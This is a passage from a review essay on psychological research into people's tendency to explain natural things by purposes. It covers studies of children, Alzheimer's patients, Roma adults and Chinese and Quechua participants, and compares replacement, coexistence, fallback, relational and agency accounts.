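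This method would get around yes-saying, because researchers could pair the same conclusion with valid and invalid arguments, so the correct answer would sometimes be yes and sometimes no. The sentences would still be ambiguous, since someone could read "in order to help animals" as a loose way of saying that rain helps them. Researchers could reduce that problem by also asking whether rain would fall if there were no animals. The same check would help with children's answers about pointy rocks.

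## Does schooling replace the tendency or only suppress it?

Someone who learned at school how mountains form may no longer have any inclination to say that they are for climbing, or she may still have the inclination but have learned to override it. Her answers would usually be the same either way. Psychologists hurried people to catch the inclination before they could override it, but haste makes people accept many kinds of false sentences. Other studies have therefore looked at people who have lost their knowledge of natural causes and people who never acquired much of it.

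### Replacement and coexistence

The *replacement account* goes back to the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. When he asked children why it gets dark at night, one answer was "so that people can go to bed". He concluded that young children think people made the natural world for a purpose, and that they give up this idea as they mature and learn. On this account, an adult who understands nightfall has replaced the earlier belief, just as someone who learns that whales are mammals stops thinking of them as fish.

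Kelemen defends the *coexistence account*, which holds that later knowledge suppresses the early inclination without replacing it. A comparison of Kant's, which the philosophers De Smedt and De Cruz (2020) discuss in *Is intuitive teleological reasoning promiscuous?*, helps explain the idea. The moon looks bigger when it is rising than when it is high in the sky, even to an astronomer who knows that it isn't. In the same way, a geologist might find it natural to think that mountains are for climbing without believing it.

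The two accounts make different predictions about unusual adults:

| Adult | Replacement | Coexistence |
|---|---|---|
| Has lost scientific knowledge | Has no old preference for purposes to return to | Prefers purposes again |
| Never had much schooling | Depends on what does the replacing | Still prefers purposes |
| Knows the causes but is bad at holding back a first answer | Has no purpose to hold back | Accepts more purposes |

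The replacement account's prediction about unschooled adults depends on what causes the replacement. If growing up and everyday experience are enough, unschooled adults should have given up explanations by purpose like everyone else. If science lessons are needed, adults who missed them should still prefer such explanations, as the coexistence account also predicts. Finding that unschooled adults prefer explanations by purpose would therefore count against the first version of replacement but not the second.

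### Patients with Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's disease damages memory, including knowledge of general facts about the world. *Inferring design* (Lombrozo, Kelemen and Zaitchik, 2007) examined how losing this knowledge affects people's explanations. *Teleological Explanation in Alzheimer's Disease* (Lombrozo and Zaitchik, 2006) had already reported part of the data, from 17 patients, 12 healthy people of about the same age and 12 young adults.

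Everyone answered ten "why" questions by choosing between a purpose and a mechanism. One question was why the sun is so bright. The purpose was "so that animals and plants have enough light to survive", and the mechanism was that chemical reactions on the sun produce light. Four questions were about things such as cars and eyes, which a purpose usually does explain. The other six were about things such as trees and mountains.

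The patients chose explanations that cite a purpose more often than either healthy group, and the difference was greatest on the six questions where a purpose is unwarranted. Lombrozo and Zaitchik argue that the patients weren't just guessing, because they reliably preferred such explanations for the cars and eyes.

That shows the patients understood the task, but they could still have guessed about the mountains. A patient who remembers what cars are for but has forgotten how mountains form might choose the purpose for the car and pick at random for the mountain. He would then choose purposes for mountains more often than a healthy adult who knows the answer. Lombrozo and Zaitchik allow for something like this when they attribute the patients' choices to "a genuine preference or ambivalence". A year later, Lombrozo and colleagues concluded more firmly that patients systematically prefer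 explanations that cite a purpose.

If the patients do prefer explanations by purpose, there is a good argument that they never lost the preference. They had been to school, and before they fell ill they presumably answered such questions as healthy people of their age do. The disease took away knowledge, and it is hard to see how that could have given them a new preference for purposes.

However, the patients may have worked out their answers on the spot rather than relied on a belief that had survived since childhood. Someone who has forgotten how clouds form still knows that animals drink water, so she could prefer "rain exists so that animals can drink" to an answer about condensation because it is the only one she understands.

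Patients also make a related mistake, which is to attribute life to things that aren't alive. In *Animist thinking in the elderly and in patients with Alzheimer's disease*, Zaitchik and Solomon asked people which things are alive. Many healthy older people attributed life to things that seem to act by themselves, such as the sun and fire. Most of the patients did too, and half of the patients also attributed life to things like cars and lamps. Zaitchik and Solomon think the disease damages people's concept of a living thing. A patient who thinks the sun is alive has some reason to think it shines for a purpose, though this would do less to explain her answers about mountains.

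Seeing purposes in nature did not lead the patients to believe in a designer. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Inside the Mind of a Creationist*, Lombrozo also asked the same people whether God or a natural process, such as evolution or plate tectonics, was responsible for the order in the world. The patients were no more likely than the others to choose God.

The patients saw more purposes in nature but were no more likely to see a designer behind it. This seems to count against Kelemen's claim that people see purposes in nature because they extend their understanding of intentions to it. But the question about God may not have been a good test, because religious views are often lifelong and a person may keep them long after forgetting what makes it rain. Kelemen's theory also allows people to think of nature as pursuing its own goals without anyone having designed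 it.

### Roma adults with little schooling

Casler and Kelemen (2008), in *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation*, compared two groups of adults from the same Roma community in Romania. The Roma are an ethnic minority in many European countries, and at the time only about a third of Romani primary-school-age children were in school. The 16 adults in the low-schooling group had attended school for less than six years on average, and 12 of them had never studied science. The 19 in the schooled group had attended for nearly 12 years and studied science for at least four of them.

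The community lived on the edge of a small tourist city, and most of its adults worked in factories, on farms or in construction. They were used to photographs, television and foreign visitors, so the task shouldn't have seemed strange. They answered Kelemen's questions about prehistoric animals and pointy rocks in Romanian, which distinguishes "because" from "so that" as English does.

The table gives the share of trials on which each group chose a purpose, with Kelemen's earlier American results for comparison.

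| Group | Nonliving things | Body parts, social purpose | Body parts, self-serving purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roma, little schooling | 58% | 53% | 64% |
| Roma, schooled | 16% | 25% | 61% |
| American adults | 11% | 19% | 67% |
| American fourth graders | 44% | 28% | 75% |
| American second graders | 72% | 61% | 72% |

The two Roma groups agreed about self-serving purposes for body parts, such as an animal having smooth skin so that it can glide through water, but they differed greatly about purposes for rocks, ponds and sand. Adults do not seem to stop finding purposes for nonliving natural things plausible just by growing older and having everyday experience of them. This counts against Piaget's view that everyone outgrows such explanations, if he meant that experience outside school was enough.

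It is less clear whether the less-schooled adults preferred purposes, because 58% is not reliably above the 50% expected from guessing. Of the 16 people, 13 chose a purpose on at least two of their four trials, and five did so on at least three. If everyone had guessed, the expected numbers would be about 11 and five.

Casler and Kelemen reply that guesses would not follow any pattern, whereas people with more years of schooling chose fewer unwarranted purposes (a correlation of –0.59). But they calculated this correlation across both groups together, so years of schooling would still predict the answers if the less-schooled people guessed and the schooled people chose physical causes. Their better reply is that an adult who already thought of nature in physical terms would have had no need to guess. Even if she didn't know how sand forms, she should have recognised broken shells as the right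 sort of reason for sand to be grainy. The less-schooled adults did not seem to find either sort of reason more natural, so they did differ from their neighbours even if they were guessing.

Something other than schooling may have caused the difference. Nobody assigned these people to attend school or not, and the families who sent their children may have been richer, been better educated, or talked more about how things work. The groups may also have differed in religious belief, but the background questions covered only schooling. In addition, the less-schooled adults heard the questions and answered aloud, while the schooled adults read them in a booklet and could look back at both answers before choosing.

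Besides science, school teaches pupils what sort of answer a questioner wants, because they spend years answering strangers' questions about things of no practical importance. The schooled Roma could have chosen physical causes for that reason. They may also have become better at holding back a first answer, an ability Casler and Kelemen did not measure.

Casler and Kelemen acknowledge that their results can't rule out replacement, since schooling might speed up a change that happens more slowly without it. They favour coexistence partly because older people in the sample, who had more experience of the world, chose no fewer purposes than younger people, and if anything slightly more. But 35 people are too few to detect a gradual effect of age. They also tested no Romani children, so they couldn't tell how much the less-schooled adults had already changed since childhood.

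### Holding back an answer

If people still think of purposes after learning the causes, those who are worse at *inhibition*, the ability to hold back a first response in favour of another, should accept more explanations by purpose. Psychologists often measure inhibition with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of words that spell a different colour. When the word "red" appears in blue ink, they must hold back "red" and say "blue". People who slow down a lot on such words have weaker inhibition by this measure.

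Kelemen, Rottman and Seston found that physical scientists were no better at inhibition than the other groups, although they accepted far fewer purpose-based explanations. Scientists must therefore reject these explanations for some reason other than unusual self-control. Either they know more, or a long education has made such explanations seem less plausible to them, as it may have for the humanities scholars.

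The puzzles in the Cognitive Reflection Test also require people to hold back a tempting answer. In both samples that Roberts, Handley and Polito tested, people who solved more of the puzzles accepted fewer unwarranted purpose-based explanations. The correlation was –0.41 among people recruited online and –0.22 among students, so reflection scores accounted for about 17% and 5% of the variation in acceptance, respectively.

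People who solved more puzzles were also better at rejecting false control sentences, which makes this weaker support for coexistence than it first appears. Those correlations were 0.41 and 0.27, about as strong as the ones for purposes, so good puzzle scores seem to go with rejecting false statements in general. Adjusting the published correlations for performance on the false controls weakens the link between reflection and purposes to about –0.24 in the online sample and –0.07 among the students. The online figure leaves some room for a specific connection with purposes, but the student figure is close to zero.

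The puzzles measure more than inhibition. Some require arithmetic, and people with more education tend to do better on them. For this reason, Roberts and his colleagues limited their online sample to people with no more than an undergraduate degree, but the participants could still differ in how much science they knew.

Casler and Kelemen also cite brain-imaging research by Kevin Dunbar and his colleagues, who found activity associated with inhibition in educated people while they gave correct answers on science tasks. This suggests that people may have to hold back some old ideas to answer correctly. It doesn't show that explanations by purpose are among those ideas. People also took no longer to reject an unwarranted purpose than to accept one.

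Most of these results could reflect either missing knowledge or weak inhibition. Alzheimer's disease damages memory, but it usually also weakens attention and self-control, so patients may choose a purpose-based explanation because they have forgotten the cause or because they can't hold back the first answer that appeals to them. The less-schooled Roma lacked science lessons, but nobody knows how their inhibition compared with their neighbours'.

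The study of scientists gives better evidence on this question, since inhibition can't explain why they accepted fewer purpose-based explanations than other people. Yet scientists given three seconds to answer accepted more of these explanations than scientists given plenty of time. The time limit can't have erased their training, so they either failed to hold back an answer or failed to recall the right one soon enough.

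Some brain diseases could separate the effects of lost knowledge and weak control over responses more clearly. People with semantic dementia lose general knowledge but often keep fairly good control over their responses, at least early on. Damage to the front of the brain can weaken that control while leaving knowledge intact. If losing knowledge is enough to make people explain things by purposes again, patients with semantic dementia should choose such explanations for mountains and rain. Patients who know how rain forms but can't hold back a first answer should choose them only if the purpose still occurs to them.

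### Purpose as a fallback

People may not need to suppress explanations by purpose when they have a better one. De Smedt and De Cruz argue that purpose is a default that people use flexibly, when other explanations are unavailable or don't seem fitting. They point out that adults know surprisingly little about mechanisms. Most people think they understand how a zip or the tides work until somebody asks them to explain it, but find it much easier to say what a zip is for.

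This reading explains the main results fairly easily. Alzheimer's patients have forgotten the mechanisms, the less-schooled Roma never learned them, and people in a hurry may not recall them in time. It also allows for people who know the mechanism well but believe in God, since they may find a purpose fitting as well as the mechanism.

Participants were usually given a mechanism. The experimenter told the Roma participants that the sand was grainy because bits of shell had broken up and mixed in, and many still preferred the answer that it was grainy so that it wouldn't blow away. So a mechanism has to be convincing as well as available, and some of those offered were not convincing. De Smedt and De Cruz object that the physical answer about pointy rocks is wrong. Lombrozo and Zaitchik's answer about the sun is also wrong, because the sun gets its energy from nuclear reactions and not chemical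 ones, and a participant could reasonably reject both answers.

The schooled Roma and the American adults chose the physical answers anyway, including the one about rocks, on well over 80% of trials. They seem to have learned a general rule that rocks have causes and not purposes, and to have used it to choose whatever physical answer they were given. They probably weren't relying on knowledge of how those rocks had formed. Such a rule would also explain why historians do as well as chemists. People could apply it very fast, which fits the large difference between hurried scientists and everyone else.

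De Smedt and De Cruz think that Kelemen gives Western schooling too much credit for limiting explanations by purpose. Quechua farmers in Peru and Bolivia, for example, look at the Pleiades in June to decide when to plant potatoes. In El Niño years, thin, high clouds make these stars look dim, so the farmers expect late, sparse rains and plant several weeks later. They understand a good deal about the weather, and they don't think that the Pleiades are for raining. But someone can predict rain well and still believe that it falls for the sake of the potatoes, so the example doesn't show that practical knowledge stops people from explaining things by purposes.

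If people fall back on purposes because they don't know the cause, teaching them the cause should help. The attempts so far have been brief. Kelemen's lesson on clouds did not reliably change children's answers about rocks. Casler and Kelemen report that when Kelemen demonstrated physical explanation more explicitly in a 2003 study, American seven- and eight-year-olds chose purposes more often. These lessons showed children what a physical explanation looks like but did not tell them why the rocks in the pictures were pointy. Davenport and Coley had more success with students by telling them when explaining by purpose is appropriate, which is closer to teaching the general rule than to teaching causes.

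The coexistence account and the fallback reading differ most over people who know the cause, believe it and have it in mind. A purpose should still tempt these people a little if the coexistence account is right, but need not occur to them at all if the fallback reading is. The scientists answering under time pressure come closest to this in these studies, but they may not have known every cause, or may have needed more time to recall it. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that purposes attract people who lack a good causal explanation, but only weak evidence that they still tempt people who have one.

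## How much do culture and religion change the tendency?

Most of the children in the studies of rocks and clouds were American, and the United States is unusually religious for a rich country. In the Bible's account of creation, God makes the sun and moon to give light, and plants to be food. A child who grows up with such stories may say rocks are for something because the adults around her talk about nature that way. If so, the tendency should be weak where few people believe in a creator. Kelemen expects to find it everywhere, because she traces it to children's understanding of intentional action, which seems to develop early in every society psychologists have studied.

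### British and American children

In *British and American children's preferences for teleo-functional explanations of the natural world*, Kelemen (2003) compared children from two countries that share a language but differ in religion. In surveys she cites, 63% of Americans and 21% of Britons said they had no doubt that God exists. She tested 48 children aged seven, eight and ten at two state schools in West London. They heard the lesson about clouds and then answered the questions about prehistoric animals and pointy rocks. She compared their answers with those of the 48 children from Oakland, California, who had already done the same task.

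The table gives the share of trials on which each group chose a purpose.

| Group | Body parts, self-serving | Body parts, social | Nonliving things, self-serving | Nonliving things, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British, age 7 | 69% | 47% | 53% | 66% |
| American, age 7 | 77% | 75% | 66% | 69% |
| British, age 8 | 80% | 33% | 63% | 63% |
| American, age 8 | 72% | 61% | 75% | 69% |
| British, age 10 | 81% | 38% | 59% | 53% |
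| American, age 10 | 75% | 28% | 41% | 47% |

For nonliving things, the British children chose a purpose 59% of the time overall and the Americans 61%. Twenty-six of the British children and 27 of the Americans chose a purpose on at least three of their four trials, while guessing would have produced about 15 in each country. A study this small could easily miss a real difference of ten percentage points. But the results don't clearly match the countries' difference in religion, since the British ten-year-olds chose purposes more often than the American ones.

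The two countries did differ over animals' bodies. American seven- and eight-year-olds often accepted that an animal had a big body so that smaller animals could shelter under it from the rain. British seven-year-olds were undecided about such explanations, and British eight-year-olds mostly rejected them. Kelemen suggests this is because American children hear more about a benevolent designer. Earlier science lessons could explain part of the gap at age seven, because all the British children had had some and the youngest Americans had not. By age eight both groups had had science lessons, so the lessons are a poor explanation for the gap at that age.

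Nationality made more difference among adults. When Kelemen asked college-educated people in university towns to write answers to questions such as "Why do thunderstorms occur?", the Americans gave purposes for nonliving things 23% of the time and the British 12%. For animals, the figures were 53% and 27%. The Americans also rated themselves more than twice as religious as the British did.

The adults wrote their own answers, while the children chose between two that Kelemen had written, so comparing them doesn't establish that culture affects only adults. British children might have thought of fewer purposes than American children if they had answered freely.

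### Religious and secular homes

Britain and America differ in more than religion, so comparing families within one country is helpful. In *God's categories*, Diesendruck and Haber (2009) questioned first and fifth graders from Orthodox and secular Jewish families in Israel. According to a summary by Rottman, Zhu and colleagues in *Cultural influences on the teleological stance*, the secular children were much less inclined to see purposes in kinds of animals and people.

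This is good evidence that religion is connected with what children say about living things. An Orthodox child who says that each kind of animal has a purpose may simply have learned that God created it for one. But the finding is about animals and people, and a secular child who denies that tigers are for anything could still think that rocks are pointy so that animals can scratch on them. Orthodox and secular children in Israel also mostly attend different schools, so their science lessons may differ too.

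The psychologist Margaret Evans studied children's beliefs about where natural things came from. According to the review *Religion and Morality*, she found that young children preferred creationist explanations whether or not their families were Christian fundamentalists. Children from non-fundamentalist families moved away from the idea that a nonhuman designer was responsible only later. Religious upbringing therefore seems to affect whether children keep a belief in creation more than whether they start with one.

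A home that isn't fundamentalist may still be religious, and children also hear about God at school and from friends. A child can also believe that God made bears without believing that bears are for something. Evans's work supports the idea that young children readily accept a creator, but it is only indirect evidence about purposes.

Adults who reject religion may still be somewhat inclined to think that nature was purposefully made. In *The divided mind of a disbeliever* (2015), Järnefelt, Canfield and Kelemen found that non-religious adults were more likely to make this judgment when they had to answer quickly. This finding bears more directly on Kelemen's theory than the sentences about trees and oxygen do, because it concerns a maker's intention. But people in a hurry make more mistakes of many kinds, and many non-religious adults grew up among believers, so their quick answers could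 come from ideas they picked up and later rejected.

### Children in China

China is a stronger test because its government is officially atheist, its philosophical traditions are not Christian, and 82% of people in one poll said they had no religious belief. Schachner, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Is the bias for function-based explanations culturally universal?*, translated the task about pointy rocks into Mandarin and gave it to 48 children in Baoding and 16 university students in Beijing. The children were first graders (nearly seven on average), second graders (about eight and a half) and fourth graders (just over nine).

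The first graders chose explanations by purpose as often for rocks and ponds as for animals' bodies. For rocks and ponds, older children chose these explanations less often, and the adults mostly rejected them. Kelemen had found a change in the same direction in America.

However, no group of Chinese children chose purposes much more than half the time, even for animals' bodies. Schachner and colleagues considered whether the children were just guessing. The variance in total scores among the first graders was more than three times what guessing would produce, so some of them must have leaned toward purposes and others toward physical causes. This is evidence that some Chinese children prefer purposes and that many do not.

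In a second experiment, 48 children explained in their own words why things such as the first mountain, river, bird and thunderstorm came to exist. Most of these children had not taken part in the earlier experiment. The table shows how they and the adults explained mountains and rivers. Some answers counted as both a purpose and a physical cause, and a few named only a maker.

| Group | Gave a purpose | Gave a physical cause | Gave no usable answer |
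|---|---|---|---|
| First graders | 28% | 44% | 28% |
| Second graders | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| Fourth graders | 16% | 69% | 9% |
| Adults | 16% | 97% | 3% |

Physical causes were more common than purposes at every age, and purposes became less common with age. The American preschoolers who explained hot deserts and loud thunder had also preferred causes when nobody suggested an answer.

Schachner and colleagues think the open questions made the children's interest in purposes look weaker than it was. Chinese schools discourage wrong answers, and the children were often nervous, so those who gave no usable answer may have had a purpose in mind but been afraid to say it. This is possible, but it is a guess. Even if every unusable answer from the first graders had been a purpose, purposes would have made up only 56% of their answers.

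When the children then had two explanations to choose from, the first graders picked the one based on purpose about as often for animals and storms as for hats and boats. The adults always picked it for hats and boats but rarely for anything natural.

Kelemen and DiYanni (2005) asked British children whether someone had made the first mountain, but the researchers who tested Chinese children had to leave this question out. The English word "someone" can include God, whereas the Mandarin word covers only people, and the researchers found no suitable substitute. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how widely Chinese children see purposes than about whether they connect those purposes with a maker.

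### Chinese students in a hurry

Rottman and colleagues gave 105 Chinese students, with an average age of 22, the same kind of speeded test that American scientists had taken. Hurried students had 5.3 seconds for each sentence, a limit based on how long other Chinese adults took to read them. Time pressure raised errors by 14 percentage points on the test sentences and by 6 points on the controls.

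The difference between those two increases is only just statistically reliable, and a tendency to answer yes may exaggerate it, because the average for the control sentences combines true and false ones. If time pressure affected only the 40 false controls out of 70, an average rise of six points would mean a rise of about ten points on those sentences, much closer to the other increase of 14. But the main analysis kept the students who did badly on the controls, so it avoids the uneven exclusions that weaken some other speeded studies.

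The Chinese students accepted fewer unwarranted purposes overall than American students had. The gap was about two-thirds as large as the typical spread of scores within a group. Rottman and colleagues suggest that a secular culture may lead people to suppress the tendency more consistently.

Science teaching is at least as good an explanation. Schachner and colleagues report that the Chinese students knew more science than comparable Americans. Among the Chinese students, those who knew more biology and geology accepted fewer purpose-based explanations. Belief in gods made no detectable difference, but so few of the students believed in gods that the study was unlikely to find one.

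Irish adults have also accepted more purpose-based explanations under time pressure. But Rottman and colleagues mention that they did not find the effect in one of their unpublished studies.

### Quechua speakers in Peru

The most culturally distant groups compared are American students and an indigenous community in Peru. In *Development of Teleological Explanations in Peruvian Quechua‐Speaking and U.S. English‐Speaking Preschoolers*, Sánchez Tapia, Gelman and colleagues (2016) asked open questions such as "Why is that mountain tall?" They questioned 61 Quechua-speaking preschoolers and adults and 72 American preschoolers and university students. The children in both countries were about five.

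Children gave purposes for nonliving natural things more often than adults did, and Quechua speakers did so more often than Americans. Nobody had suggested a purpose to them. The researchers stress that the age differences were distinct from the cultural ones. It would therefore be a mistake to think that Quechua-speaking adults reason like American children.

It is hard to say what caused the cultural difference. Rottman and colleagues describe the Quechua community as more religious, less schooled and more dependent on farming than the American participants. Any of these could lead people to explain mountains by their purposes.

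Farming may encourage explanations by purpose because it gives people practical reasons to ask what things are for. Gelman, Mannheim and colleagues (2015), in *Teleological talk in parent–child conversations in Quechua*, recorded 36 parents and their three- to five-year-olds looking at a picture book in a farming and herding community near Cuzco. The pairs made 668 remarks about purpose, though ten pairs made none. Many parents mostly just named each picture and said what the thing was for. Parents in California, by contrast, had mostly given causes when answering their children's questions.

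Two-thirds of the remarks about purpose were about a benefit to somebody or something else, usually people, and only 3% were about a benefit to the thing itself. Purpose came up three times as often in remarks about domestic animals as in those about wild ones.

Many of these remarks may be correct. Over many generations, farmers have bred corn and llamas for food, wool and transport, so today's corn and llamas exist partly because of what they do for people. They therefore pass Wright's test, which a mountain does not. The picture book had too few mountains, rivers or rocks for the conversations to show how these families talk about nonliving things.

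### What recurs and what varies

In America, China and Peru, children accepted or offered more purposes for nonliving natural things than the adults in the same study. The tendency therefore probably doesn't come only from Christianity or Western culture. Its strength was much less consistent across countries. American seven- and eight-year-olds clearly preferred purposes for rocks, while Chinese children of similar ages were closer to an even split. Views about who benefits also differed. American children often accepted that an animal's body serves other animals, British children mostly didn't, and Quechua-speaking families talked mainly about benefits to people.

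A pattern that recurs in different cultures need not be inborn, because children could learn to look for purposes from experiences that all societies share. Everywhere, children know fewer natural causes than adults do, live among artifacts and hear people talk about what things are for. Religion may also be a shared experience. Even in China, many people honour their ancestors or consult fortune-tellers, and Kelemen doubts that a society without any religion exists. The comparisons are strong evidence against a single local source for the tendency, but they don't distinguish Kelemen's explanation from one based on shared experience.

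### Purpose as a relationship

These studies treat the statement that clouds are for raining as a mistake about why clouds exist. The psychologists ojalehto, Waxman and Medin dispute this in *Teleological reasoning about nature*. They propose that the statement describes a relationship between things from the point of view of one of them. For an animal that needs water, clouds are for raining, and for a bird, a pine tree is for nesting in. The psychologists call their account *relational-deictic*. Linguists use "deictic" for words such as "here", whose meaning depends on who is speaking.

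Asked whether pine trees grow in the California mountains because they are homes for birds, one person might say no, because pines grow from seeds. Another might say yes, because the birds eat harmful insects and scatter seeds, and pines do badly where the birds have left. The second person is thinking about how trees and birds depend on each other, and she need not believe that anyone designed the trees. She can also agree that pines are for shade or for food, depending on which animal she has in mind.

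ojalehto and colleagues argue that their account solves two puzzles about promiscuous teleology. One concerns development. Babies already distinguish living beings from artifacts, and preschoolers know a good deal about how the two differ, so it would be strange if school-age children confused them when thinking about purpose.

Kelemen holds that adults without much Western schooling keep unwarranted beliefs about purposes in nature. Yet many indigenous people understand the plants and animals around them better than most schooled Westerners do. The Itza' Maya, for example, say that animals help plants by spreading their seeds. Menominee people in the United States point out that porcupines can kill trees by stripping their bark but help the forest by letting in light. These statements accurately describe ecological relationships, though they resemble ones that psychologists count as mistakes.

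On this view, Western schools teach children to consider each thing separately and to leave out points of view. Children may choose fewer purposes as they get older partly because they learn what kind of answer their teachers prefer. Someone who wants to know how trees fit into a forest would find "because they grow from seeds" a poor answer, even though it is true. The account also fits the finding that Alzheimer's patients accepted more purposes but were not more likely to credit God with the order in nature.

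Kelemen offered an answer to the puzzle about development before ojalehto and colleagues raised it. In her 2003 paper, she says children can tell natural things from artifacts and treat natural things only as "quasi-artifacts". For example, a child can know that nobody built a mountain and still think it is for climbing.

The puzzle about culture is harder to dismiss, but knowing what depends on what is different from knowing why something exists. Sometimes the two coincide. If birds that nest in pines keep the pines alive, the pines are there partly because they house birds. Nothing similar is true of a pointy rock, so the relational account is more convincing for living things than for the nonliving things at the centre of the dispute.

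It also doesn't easily explain some of the purposes children choose. British and American children accepted self-serving purposes for nonliving things about as readily as social ones. The self-serving explanations included that sand is grainy so that the wind won't blow it away, and that a pond is still so that it won't spill. No animal benefits in either case, so a child who accepts these explanations can't be taking an animal's point of view.

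Kelemen and her colleagues have replied mainly with the evidence from China. Chinese adults tend to group things by how they are related, for example pairing a monkey with a banana rather than with a panda. If thinking about relationships makes explanations by purpose attractive, they argue, Chinese adults should accept more of them than Westerners do. But Chinese students accepted fewer, and Chinese adults who had plenty of time limited such explanations much as American adults do.

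This reply is weaker than it looks. Schachner and colleagues acknowledge they did not measure how their participants grouped things. Grouping monkeys with bananas is also very different from knowing how porcupines affect a forest. The Chinese adults were university students, who had spent years in the kind of schooling that ojalehto and colleagues think discourages relational answers. The results count against the idea that any habit of relational thinking makes people accept purpose-based explanations, but they provide little evidence about the Maya or the Menominee.

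A better test, of a kind ojalehto and colleagues have suggested, would offer people a cause that also involves relationships, such as "trees exist because birds and insects spread their pollen and seeds." If children choose purposes because they like answers that connect things, they should find this cause just as attractive. If they still prefer the purpose, they must also have another reason for choosing it.

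Researchers could also compare people within one indigenous community who have the same amount of schooling but differ in how well they know the local plants and animals. On the relational account, the experts should accept more purpose-based explanations than their neighbours, while Kelemen's theory suggests they should accept fewer, at least for things whose causes they know. The study would need to include rocks and mountains, because purpose-based explanations of living things are often partly true.

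## What makes an explanation by purpose seem right?

Someone who agrees that trees exist so that birds can nest in them could have any of several reasons. She may believe that God or Nature provided the trees for the birds, she may have noticed how well a forked branch holds a nest, or she may think that nesting birds helped produce the trees, for example by spreading seeds.

Psychologists have proposed an account of the judgment based on each of these reasons. The *agency account* holds that people accept a purpose because they assume that somebody made the thing, or that Nature acts on purpose. The *fit account* holds that they accept it because the thing's form suits that purpose. The *causal account* holds that they accept a purpose when they think it helped bring the thing about, which is roughly Wright's condition.

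### Did somebody make the first river?

Kelemen's theory is an agency account, so it predicts that children who see purposes in nature will also tend to believe that somebody made it. Kelemen and DiYanni (2005), in *Intuitions About Origins*, tested this with 55 children at two state schools in West London, 31 aged six or seven and 24 aged nine or ten.

The children saw photographs of a thunderstorm, a flood, a mountain, a river, a bird, a monkey, a hat and a boat. They first explained in their own words why "the first ever" one of each existed or occurred. Then they chose between a purpose and a physical cause. Finally, the experimenter asked whether someone or something had made the first one exist or whether it "just happened".

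When the children answered in their own words, they explained the animals, the mountain and the river by purposes more often than by anything else, but they mostly gave physical causes for the storm and the flood. They offered purposes more readily than the preschoolers who had explained why deserts are hot and thunder is loud, perhaps because "Why did the first river exist?" is easier to take as a question about purpose.

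Children who more often said that somebody had made the natural things also gave more purposes for them. The correlation was 0.30 for purposes they thought of themselves and 0.31 for purposes they chose. When Kelemen and DiYanni allowed for age, the correlations fell to 0.27 and 0.24. These are statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for a link only in the predicted direction. A correlation of 0.30 means that one set of answers accounts for only 9% of the variation in the other.

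Some children mentioned a maker without prompting when they explained why the first river existed, but they were no more likely than the others to give a purpose. Kelemen and DiYanni suggest that a child who has named a purpose may see no need to mention the maker. The children's answers about hats and boats support this suggestion. Most agreed that these things have both a purpose and a maker, but few mentioned both in their own explanations.

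The difference between the age groups is harder for the agency account to explain. Older and younger children named purposes for the mountain and the river about equally often, but the younger children said somebody had made these things 53% of the time, and the older ones only 27%. Some of the older children therefore probably gave a river a purpose without believing anyone had made it. Kelemen and DiYanni think the physical answers in the second task reminded the older children of science they had half learned. If so, these children gave up their belief in a maker easily.

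The correlations also don't show which belief came first. The question about makers always came last, so a child who had just said that a river is for fish could easily have concluded that somebody must have put it there. Kelemen and DiYanni doubt that children would bother to make their answers consistent in this way. Both beliefs could also come from not knowing how rivers form, since children who gave more physical causes gave fewer purposes and were less likely to believe in a maker.

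Researchers could settle this with an experiment that changes what children believe. For example, they could tell some children that somebody built the hills on an imaginary planet and others that wind and rain shaped them, then ask both groups what the hills are for.

### Are children "intuitive theists"?

When the London children said who had made the natural things, they named God more than 80% of the time, while they usually credited hats and boats to people. This contradicts Piaget's view that young children believe people made the natural world. Before these results were published, Kelemen used them in *Are Children "Intuitive Theists"?* (2004) to argue that children are inclined to see nature as the work of a nonhuman designer.

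She does not mean that five-year-olds have a theology or religious feelings. Her argument is that by about five they have all the abilities they would need to think of nature in this way:

- They can keep in mind somebody they can't see. Three- and four-year-olds already do this with imaginary companions, to whom they attribute wishes, opinions and personalities.
- They can think of that somebody as having an unusual mind. The psychologist Justin Barrett and his colleagues showed children a cracker box with pebbles in it. When they asked what a person who hadn't looked inside would expect to find, more and more children from age four said crackers. But at every age, the children said that God would know about the pebbles.
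- They are starting to understand that a thing's purpose can come from what its designer intended, as the research on artifacts shows.

With these abilities, a child can see nature as designed, but she might not think of the idea herself. Kelemen acknowledges a milder hypothesis, that children easily absorb the religious ideas of the adults around them but would not invent a designer without them. The children in Barrett's study had Protestant upbringings. School records listed 40% of the London children as Christian, 31% as Muslim, and only 11% as having no religion. Neither study can therefore distinguish between the two hypotheses.

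The phrase "intuitive theist" also fits the London children's answers about animals better than their answers about mountains and rivers. They said 66% of the time that somebody had made the first animals, but only 42% of the time that somebody had made the first mountain and river. Kelemen calls her conclusion tentative.

### God, Nature and the river that wants to reach the sea

Adults who believe in an agent behind nature are also more likely to accept unwarranted purposes. Liquin and Lombrozo, in *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations*, had 171 American adults judge unwarranted purposes and then rate their agreement with several statements on a five-point scale. The odds of accepting an unwarranted purpose were about 50% higher for each additional point of agreement that "Nature is a powerful being", and about 20% higher for each additional point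 of agreement that God designed the current traits of living things.

Agreeing that God created the *first* living things made no reliable difference. This would make sense if people link purposes to an agent who shapes things as they are now, rather than one who only started life. But the experiment didn't compare the two statements directly, so the difference between them may be due to chance.

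A person might accept that rivers flow downstream to get to the ocean because she thinks God laid them out that way, or because she half thinks of the river as wanting to get there. Roberts, Handley and Polito (2021), in *The Design Stance, Intentional Stance, and Teleological Beliefs About Biological and Nonbiological Natural Entities*, looked for both ideas in three large online studies. Belief in supernatural agents and *anthropomorphism*, the tendency to attribute human qualities to things that aren't human, each independently predicted acceptance of such purposes. They conclude that people can come to believe in natural purposes in two separate ways.

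In the three studies, Roberts and his colleagues also found that a general tendency to accept false explanations could not account for why religious people accept more purposes.

Unlike the design stance in these studies, Dennett's doesn't require a designer. People can use a heart's function to predict what it will do while believing that nobody designed it. An adult who treats a river as having a function may therefore not be thinking of an agent. *Reasons Things Happen for a Reason* objects that psychologists have long alluded to Dennett's theory without fully engaging with its three stances.

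### Why are Sally's caves large?

Lombrozo and Carey tested the causal account by telling people how things had come about. One of their stories was about Sally, who owns a canyon park where tourists come to picnic in the caves. It had three versions:

- **Design.** The best caves are large enough to produce an echo, so Sally enlarges them all to make the echoes louder.
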